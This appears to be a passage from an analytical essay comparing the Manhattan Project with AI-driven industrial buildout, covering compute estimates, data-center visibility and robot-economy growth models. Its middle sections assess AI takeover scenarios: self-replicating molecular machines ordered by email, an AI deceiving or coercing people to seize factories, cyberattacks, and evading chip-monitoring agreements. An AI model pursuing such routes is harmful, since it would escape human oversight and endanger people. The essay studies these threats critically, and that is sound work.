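This gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations, or half that with the Manhattan Project's share. Berg and Ho also extrapolated the chipmaker Nvidia's sales and estimated hardware equal to 27 million of its H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit. They concluded that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used and two years ahead of the existing trend.

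Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which the gas power stations planned for 2027 could supply. But Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center to have 5 million H100-equivalents when it is finished in 2027, and estimates that it will need 3.3 gigawatts. At that ratio, the national project would need about 18 gigawatts. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed use only 40 percent of their rated power, but in practice they use much more. The project might still find 18 gigawatts nationwide, but it would probably have to split the training among several sites.

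Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act to get power equipment quickly. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. Officials rate the most urgent orders DX and the rest DO. This is a simpler version of the wartime system in which Groves had his AAA rating. The government uses the act regularly and invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

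The act could give a national project priority for American turbines and transformers. Berg and Ho also expect it to let the government requisition electricity from nearby power stations. That is less certain, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The president can still direct how companies allocate supplies, and in 2001 the government used this authority to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility. Congress must renew most of the act's powers every few years.

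Chips would be harder to secure. The government could order Nvidia to supply the project first, but most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, where the act does not apply. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply.

### What companies have done instead

Private companies have since invested on the scale that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project. In early 2026, AI investment reached the same share of economic output as NASA's spending at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s, and its *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, a year before the national project would have had 27 million.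 In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, equal to 2 million H100s.

But nobody has pooled these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and they compete with one another.

Leading AI models have also needed far less computing than a national project could provide. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Berg and Ho's training run would be at least 2,000 times larger. Abilene could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Kaplan's statement does not rule out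 that Anthropic's largest models used more, as a commenter points out under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

Companies want enormous data centers partly to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had one customer and a clear test of success, AI companies sell many services and have no agreed point at which the work is done.

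AI data centers also depend on investors, whereas Groves's funding was secure as long as the War Department wanted the bomb. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October 2026 after its profits and revenue disappointed investors. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in that quarter. All three still planned to invest more in 2027, but a loss of investor confidence could slow construction much faster than a shortage of turbines.

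Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for six years and its data center buildings for seven to 40. The Manhattan Project's K-25 plant enriched uranium for about 40 years, but a company that stopped buying AI chips would have little competitive hardware left within a few years. Much of AI investment therefore has to continue indefinitely just to keep capacity from shrinking.

### How visible data centers are

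Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a poor analogy partly because large data centers are hard to hide. Their cooling equipment must be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and thousands of workers from many companies know where the sites are. Even so, Epoch AI's public database in September 2026 covered 86 sites with only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though governments can presumably find more.

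A photograph of a data center does not show who is using it or for what. The problem is worse if, as Kaplan's figure implies, a training run of 10^26 operations could occupy a small part of a large site for a few weeks. backslashN argues that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Rival states can watch a country's total capacity grow, but they could miss the training of an important model.

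### What data centers could contribute to making things

A data center turns electricity into information and heat. AI running there can design and simulate a machine, write its control software and write instructions for people to build it. The IEA expects AI to speed up industrial design and to cut energy costs in the most energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points.

Data centers can't replace production plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Abilene has more than three times Oak Ridge's power supply but no equipment for processing materials, and its servers can't be converted into pumps or machine tools. Its power stations, transformers and grid connection could serve a factory instead, which would save some time, but the factory would still have to be built and equipped. The chip industry has some of the world's most precise machinery, but most of it can only make chips.

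For now, data centers may slow the growth of other industries, because factories need the same turbines, transformers and electricians. Robots would let the AI in data centers do physical work more directly, but existing factories would have to make the first large batches of robots.

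## Whether a superintelligent AI could avoid the need for new industry

People who expect a rapid AI takeover have proposed three ways an AI could do without new factories: building molecular machines that copy themselves, taking control of existing industry, and using an advantage in information, such as skill at cyberattack. Whether any of these would be enough depends on what the AI is trying to achieve.

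### Harming people, winning control and surviving

Arguments about AI catastrophe often treat three outcomes as one, although each needs a different industrial base.

| Outcome | What it requires | Industry needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harming people on a large scale | An existing weapon, or one that a small group can make | Possibly very little, as some biological programs suggest |
| Winning control | Making rivals obey and preventing them from retaliating | Armed forces or other means of coercion, whether new or taken over |
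| Surviving without people | Electricity, repairs and replacement chips | Much of a modern industrial base, or robots that can rebuild one |

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examines the most extreme case, human extinction. He and his colleagues concluded that to cause it, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control key physical systems such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and survive without human support. It would need that independence to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

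*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that an AI that had already won control could take billions of years to carry out its plans. That is a good answer to Vermeer on extinction, but it makes winning control the hard part. Rivals can fight back until the AI has control, so it can't safely wait decades for factories.

### Molecular machines that copy themselves

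Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario replaces factories with machines the size of molecules. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from his research institute, MIRI, describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. The AI then bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins, which form a primitive factory too small to see. This factory builds better machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. In a 2008 version, Yudkowsky imagined the process might take about a week. He calls the scenario a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to find something at least as good.

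The scenario has three premises. Molecular machines must be able to copy themselves and build other things to order. The AI must be able to design the first ones with few experiments, if any. Existing companies and a few helpers must be able to supply everything it needs to start. The last premise is the easiest to accept, since companies already sell custom DNA and proteins, although many DNA suppliers screen their orders.

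Replication largely overcomes critics' objection that a vial of protein is a tiny amount of material. A milligram of machines would reach a tonne after 30 doublings, which would take a month at one doubling a day, or two and a half years at one a month. That assumes every copy has enough energy and raw materials. Bacteria in a flask can double three times an hour, but they stop within a day or so because they run out of food.

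Bacteria also show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible. Cyanobacteria live on little more than sunlight, air, water and minerals. But bacteria prove only that machines with the abilities of bacteria can exist, and Yudkowsky's machines would have to do much more and follow an AI's instructions. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, an essay critical of the scenario, notes that each machine would be too small to do much computing, so the AI would have to stay connected to the tiny factory and direct it.

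The premise about experiments is the weakest. Yudkowsky recalls that critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did so in 2020. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has built.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has a few simple rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Physicists also know the equations that govern molecules, but solving them exactly for anything as large as a protein takes far too much computing. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment. A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than people, and it could plan many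 to run at once, but nobody knows even roughly how many it would need.

Attempts to build molecular machines from diamond, which is attractive for its stiffness and strength, have a poor record. In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. Its publications were almost all theory and simulation. The only experimental group, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images and switched to silicon. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

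Results have improved recently at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe placing carbon atoms on silicon two at a time, building patterns of up to 18 atoms. Each kind of step succeeded 84 to 97 percent of the time. They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and needed a fresh tool molecule for every transfer.

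Removing atoms has gone better still. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that the first tool they tried gave the intended result only about half the time. A redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a less extreme 77 kelvin. The longest sequences still involved only about ten atoms. This is progress on a problem that had defeated earlier researchers, but it is a very long way from a machine that can copy itself.

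### Epoch AI's method and a rough estimate

Many researchers have studied how much AI might speed up economic growth, but a growth rate does not reveal when a particular machine will exist. In the July 2026 essay that complained about this gap, Epoch AI proposes three steps for estimating how hard a specific technology would be to develop:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
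2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies exist, how fast they work and what physical equipment they can use.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

It knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build.

Engineers have made successful estimates of this kind before, without relying on assumptions about AI. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose only successful estimates as examples.

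A more serious objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI responds by assuming something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But their failure would not show that a smarter AI would also fail, since it might find an easier design.

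The carbon-placing work at CBN Nano Technologies provides enough numbers for a rough estimate. Suppose the technology is a machine of a billion atoms that builds a copy of itself by placing carbon atoms in pairs. Eric Drexler, who popularized molecular manufacturing, assumed a machine of about that size in 1986. Suppose also that a million AIs, each as good as the best human researchers, can direct existing laboratories and their staff.

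Each copy would take 500 million steps. To have an even chance of a flawless copy, the machine could fail only about once in 700 million steps. Cowie and colleagues failed between 3 and 16 times in a hundred. Confirming such reliability would take about two billion trials without a failure. A thousand instruments could finish in under a month at one trial a second, but would need about 40 years at ten minutes a trial. Trials are slow now because the researchers take a new image after each small movement.

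A design that tolerates mistakes would make the task much easier. Living cells correct most copying errors and survive many faulty parts. If the machine could repair all but one in a million of its errors, a failure rate of one in 700 steps would be good enough, and that is far closer to what laboratories can already do.

The AIs could redesign tools and interpret images very quickly, but chemists would still have to make each new tool, and someone would have to test it. Finishing the work in a few years therefore looks possible, though not in a few weeks, if the machine can repair its errors and the instruments become much faster. At roughly $1 million each, a thousand low-temperature microscopes would cost about $1 billion, or 3 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. On these assumptions, molecular machines would need only a small, specialized industry.

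The estimate is probably optimistic because it leaves out the supply of tool molecules and the development of the machine's other parts. It also has little bearing on Yudkowsky's protein machines. These would be easier to manufacture, because cells already make proteins in enormous numbers, and the main difficulty would be designing them.

### Using factories that already exist

Other scenarios rely on existing industry and need no exotic technology. They assume that this industry can make what the AI needs, that the AI can direct it, and that the factories keep working for long enough. The AI might break into companies' computers, pay suppliers with money it had earned or stolen, or persuade, threaten or deceive the people in charge.

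The Manhattan Project is good evidence that people will build things without knowing what they are for. Most of its workers learned about the bomb only after Hiroshima, and the young women who ran Y-12's calutrons did not know they were enriching uranium. But the workers knew they were working for their own government in wartime, and Groves had that government's money and legal powers. An AI posing as an ordinary company would have to satisfy banks, tax authorities and suspicious suppliers, which would be easier for a small laboratory than for a site like Hanford.

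Critics of takeover scenarios also doubt that an AI could win the loyalty of large numbers of people through text and video. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who considers a sudden takeover likely, replies that Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence. This example supports his view that one agent can take over a state's industry, but it is weaker evidence that this could happen quickly, since Stalin started from a senior post in the ruling party and needed years to remove his rivals.

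An AI that controls a factory can also make only what that factory is able to produce. If it designed a weapon that needed a new kind of plant, it might make fewer mistakes than DuPont did at Hanford, but it would face similar delays. It could avoid those delays by ordering familiar weapons such as drones, but rival states can make those too.

### Whether industry would survive a conflict

An AI that won a war against humans could be left with factories that no longer work. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues that an AI would do better to cooperate with people, because they run the power grid and make the AI's hardware. One reader replied that an unfriendly AI would also cooperate, but only until it no longer needed people.

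In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that almost as soon as AI matches human abilities, it will be able to survive indefinitely without people. In a debate about this, he asked a critic to imagine that everyone had died, leaving one AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would collect more chips and panels, and build more robots from scrap.

The critic answered that power grids would fail within days or weeks, and that the equipment would soon break down without modern supply chains. Byrnes replied that the AI in his scenario did not use the grid, that solar panels can work for 30 years and that chips can last for decades. The critic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. In a separate discussion, another skeptic suspected that each generation of scrap-built robots would be less precise than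 the last, so the process would stall.

Byrnes grants that making new chips would take a long time. He suggests that the AI could build huge numbers of simple chipmaking machines that are too slow for any company to run profitably. Whether it could do this depends mainly on how fast its robots multiply. Two robots would need 19 doublings to become a million. If they doubled every year, they would reach a million before the solar panels wore out, but doubling every two years would take too long.

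His argument also depends on the unusual prediction that a future type of AI will need only about one gaming chip to match a person. Today's leading models run on groups of data center chips that rooftop solar panels could not power. A slow recovery is also safe only if nobody is left to interfere. Byrnes therefore makes a reasonable case that some AI could eventually rebuild after a catastrophe, but a much weaker case that it could do so while organized opponents survived.

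An AI could reduce this risk by waiting. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies, secretly build a robot workforce and only then kill the remaining people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence without a war as AI takes over more of the economy. At the extreme, that economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to live. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), sufficiently independent AI systems could keep expanding even as the human population declined.

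These slower scenarios are more plausible industrially because the factories keep running. They still need an enormous industrial base, but people would build it for their own reasons and the AI would inherit it. But the AI would give up speed, and other states would have years to notice what was happening.

### An advantage in information

A cyberattack needs the least new industry, because an AI could carry it out entirely on existing computers. For the attack to be decisive, though, the AI would have to find weaknesses faster than its opponents could fix them, reach the systems that mattered most and do damage that lasted long enough to exploit.

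In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts. However, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had no active defenders, the model's safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up the opportunities that a hostile one would need, for example by securing vulnerable computers first. Byrnes doubts that this would work against a superintelligence that appeared suddenly, because it would find opportunities that weaker systems had missed. If he is right, the superintelligence's advantage would be largest at the start, before anyone had time to disconnect important systems or train a comparable defender.

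Even a side with a very large advantage in information needs physical equipment to act on it. Britain's codebreaking center at Bletchley Park employed about 9,000 people by early 1945 and read many secret German messages. The messages helped the Allies find submarines, but the Allies still needed ships and aircraft to sink them.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. The worm's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first, so even this weapon required some specialized equipment.

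A superintelligent attacker could strike far more targets at once, and might do great harm by shutting down power grids or hospitals. That would not by itself make a country surrender, and submarines at sea might still be able to launch nuclear missiles. Attacking its rivals' grids could also cut off the chips and equipment the AI needed from them.

A state that already had powerful armed forces would gain the most from such an attack, because it could strike while its rival's radar and communications were down. An AI acting alone would first have to take control of such a state or persuade its leaders to act.

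## How fast AI and robots could build an industrial base

An AI that needed new industry might build it much faster than people ever have. Physical production grows slowly today partly because people can't manufacture workers, so a country that doubled its factories would lack the workers to run the new ones. Robots that could do every physical job would remove that limit. Machines could then build more machines without human labor, and the rapidly accelerating growth that might follow is called an industrial explosion.

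### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this growth to pass through three stages. They call the essay a rough research note and ask for feedback.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People following an AI's instructions | One-time gain of about tenfold |
| Robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
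| Nanotechnology | Machines on the scale of molecules | Doubling in days or weeks |

While people still did the work, they might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double workers' productivity, that better management would triple what firms produce, and that office workers displaced by AI would double the number of manual workers. Together, these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to tenfold.

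A tripling of output from better management looks high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reports from American data that a manufacturing plant near the top of its industry gets about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, which would add less than 20 percent to output. Using that figure instead of a tripling would bring the total gain nearer to fivefold. The two estimates may measure productivity differently, but extra workers would also need extra machines, ore and electricity, which could limit the gain.

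In the robot factories, many kinds of machine would make parts for one another, so the whole system would reproduce even though no single robot copied itself. It would also reproduce faster with practice. Across the economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five doublings. Halving the cost of a robot would roughly halve the time the system takes to double in size.

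Nanotechnology would be faster still because small things copy themselves more quickly than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use such animals, which have brains and fairly complex behavior, to estimate the fastest rate at which machines might copy themselves.

By their own figures, reaching that speed would take years. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take 18 months. The doubling time falls below a week after about six years, when there are roughly 260,000 times as many robots as at the start. This would take about two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and about ten if it halved after every five.

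### How long a factory takes to copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar get their one-year figure mainly by dividing the value of a factory's buildings and machinery by the value the factory adds each year. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million a year would need two years to produce its own value. For all of American manufacturing in 2022, the calculation is:

$5.4 trillion of physical capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value a year = about 2.1 years

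The essay gives both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, because $2.6 billion would be the output of one medium-sized company. The error doesn't affect the result. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose superhuman management would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. They expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labor costs they left out.

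As a check, the paper considers a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the paper lengthens this to one or two years to allow for building new robot factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI labor would be cheap. The appendix nevertheless concludes with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades", so one to three years is a fairer summary than one.

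The manufacturing estimate's more basic weakness is that it treats all factory output, including food and medicines, as if it could become new factories. A better estimate has to track the goods used to make machines.

### Binder's input-output method

Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize for war. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies it to an economy without human workers:

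1. Take the US government's tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. They give the steel, electricity and other goods that each industry uses per dollar of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, and the rate at which they wear out.
3. Replace every worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a robot. Binder assumes $30,000 per robot.
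4. Reinvest all output, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

The last step solves the equation *x = Ax + Dx + gBx*. Here *x* is the output of each industry, *A* the goods that production uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, *B* the equipment needed for each dollar of annual output, and *g* the growth rate.

Suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of that product, takes another 5 cents to replace worn-out equipment, and requires equipment worth 75 cents. That leaves 45 cents of every dollar for new equipment, enough for the economy to grow at 60 percent a year. With continuous reinvestment, output doubles in about 14 months.

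The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the complications one at a time, using a slightly different set of 398 sectors. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time at present working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
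| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If an automated economy reinvested all its output, it could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. For comparison, Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

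By Binder's technical figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run day and night, before counting any of the other complications. These figures don't support his further claim that such a rise would not slow growth significantly.

The method is conservative in one respect, since it assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires. But it also assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that robots will soon be good enough to achieve it.

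### Why growth would start slowly

The one-year figure applies to an economy already arranged for growth. Machinery would make up 17 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with about 1 percent in the United States now. Construction would make up almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent now.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy, using 71 broader sectors and holding living standards constant. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because both start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, taking 4.3 years to double their output at present working hours. Running everything day and night shortens this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four. The next doubling takes about two more years. The model projects more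 than 20 million robots by the fourth year.

Binder also modeled stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts. This saved at most a few months, because people were still using most of them and much of the rest was housing.

Doubling the American electricity supply would mean adding roughly 500 gigawatts, about 500 times what the Stargate Abilene data center needs, so rivals would almost certainly notice.

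### Faster methods and the energy limit

In his third installment, Binder looks for faster ways to use existing and historical technology. He removes offices, drivers' cabs and other things that exist only for human workers, and he allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also revives old production methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers but less machinery per ton than a modern one, which is a good trade once labor is almost free. These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

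At such speeds, construction delays matter much more. In a simple version of Binder's model, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g = k·e^(−gL)*, where *k* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the delay. With a six-month delay, raising *k* from 2 to 10 per year shortens the doubling time from about seven months to about three. Without the delay, an economy with *k* = 10 would double in 25 days.

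Binder has also calculated a limit on growth for much more advanced technology, based on energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The number of panels could then grow by at most 10 percent a day, doubling in about a week, even if nothing else limited growth.

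With today's technology, the electricity industry of a solar-powered economy would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder designs a much lighter system with thin plastic panels that need to last only a year, iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line. This system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. When he includes the factories that make the system and the time it takes to build them, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days.

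Molecular machines would face a similar limit if they had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If they did all their work where they collected the sunlight, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days. That roughly agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate based on animals. But the design assumes decades of engineering progress, and the doubling time applies only to energy production. Chips and robots need longer supply chains and might hold growth back more.

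### From 10,000 robots to the Manhattan Project's workforce

Suppose a country has 10,000 robots, each able to replace one worker in any job. The number of times its robot fleet must double to match a historical workforce is log₂(workforce / 10,000).

| Workforce | People | Doublings | At one year each | At two years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | 125,310 | 3.6 | 3.6 years | 7.3 years |
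| Manhattan Project with suppliers, rough estimate | 250,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |
| Apollo with suppliers, peak | 300,000 | 4.9 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| All of NASA and its contractors, 1965 | 411,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 years | 10.7 years |

The Manhattan Project itself reached its peak workforce in 22 months, because it could hire people who already existed.

Robots might not need to match these numbers. If each one worked around the clock and replaced three people on eight-hour shifts, about 42,000 robots could do the work of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. A stock of 10,000 robots would reach that number in about two doublings, but the robots busy making more robots would not be available to build an enrichment plant.

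Ordinary factories could also supply the robots much sooner than this kind of doubling. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch AI considers it plausible that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. At 5 million a year, they would make 125,310 in about nine days.

But nine days of robot production would not be equivalent to a Manhattan Project. The count leaves out the steel, pumps, uranium and electricity the workers used, and DuPont's experience in building chemical plants. It also depends on robots being able to do skilled trades. Building enough robots is probably one of the easier requirements.

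### Reliability, repair and tacit knowledge

All these models assume that robots can do everything people do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and technology writer Timothy B. Lee debate when that might be true. They ask when AI could be self-sufficient, meaning it could keep its power plants, mines and chip factories running and expanding if every human died.

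| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Lee's first doubt is about the robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Human bodies also heal and can work for decades. A prototype robot that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days may be impressive but useless in a factory. Lee gives the example of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

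Cotra replies that control software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and that AI is improving quickly. She concedes that robot hands may be a serious obstacle and would like to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million.

Reliability strongly affects doubling times. Suppose robots could double their number in a year if none failed. If they lasted three years on average, doubling would take 1.9 years. If they lasted less than about 17 months on average, their number would shrink. Binder's model includes wear, but it uses rates for existing industrial equipment, which humanoid robots may not match.

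Lee's other main objection concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing if people are still around to teach the AI than if it has turned against them, which would be closer to Lee's thought experiment.

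Binder's method could also miss a bottleneck in chips, because averages for a whole sector can hide a shortage of one machine. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he admitted he had not looked into it in detail.

Lee expects robots to do 99 percent of many jobs, with people doing the rest in scattered places such as a mine in Chile. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from other tasks could move to the remaining ones. This argument applies to an economy with willing workers, but not to an AI trying to survive without people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

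Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when a fully capable robot prototype will exist. They disagree less about manufacturing than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Starting from 10,000 robots and doubling the number every year would take 13 to 17 years, which is within his range.

### Institutions

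Even with capable robots, industrial projects would still have to get through planning approval, corporate decision-making and legal challenges. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as the starting point of analysis and ask how to test drugs faster.

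A robot factory would face similar obstacles, including permits, safety rules and slow connections to the grid. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it could stop the robots. He argues that if one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighboring state, and that a country that refused them would fall behind those that accepted them. He calls a few years' delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive.

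That is fair for a long-range economic forecast, but a few years could decide whether one country gains a decisive lead. Governments can also remove many of these obstacles when they feel threatened. Groves got AAA priority ratings, and Stalin's builders could start work without approved designs. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for ordinary commercial growth than for a military crash program.

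### What a head start would be worth

Binder calculates that when economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. But this applies only once both economies are growing at that rate. In his model of the transition at present working hours, the leader's electricity output reaches four times its original level after 6.2 years. An equally large rival that started two years later would by then have almost doubled its own output, so the leader would be producing about twice as much electricity.

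Shorter leads give a much smaller advantage. Even at full speed, a six-month lead gives about 40 percent more production, and a three-month lead gives less than 20 percent more. A country that reached superintelligence a few months before its rivals would not gain an overwhelming industrial advantage from that lead alone, unless it could stop them from catching up.

A country might also try to outgrow all other countries combined. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage without any attack. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so it would have to triple its output to match the rest. With electricity as a guide to output, Binder's transition model implies that this would take more than five years at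 present working hours, or about three if everything ran day and night and there were no construction delays. Both figures assume that no other country grows.

Output can also understate a lead in technology. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That may be true if the leader uses its extra output to make much better weapons. But in 1950 the United States could not dominate the Soviet Union, which had just tested an atomic bomb, despite producing more than three times as much steel and electricity.

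Other states would have time to respond. They could build their own robots, attack the new plants, or withhold materials and machines. Advanced chipmaking, for instance, depends on equipment from one Dutch company, ASML. But these states might still misjudge what the plants were for, since a factory that makes construction robots could also make military ones.

These models do not limit how fast an AI could build industry if it went straight to molecular machines, for example by ordering the parts by mail. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology before robot factories existed, and Cotra doubts that anyone can assign this a very low probability. Rivals watching for new steelworks and power stations would then have little warning.
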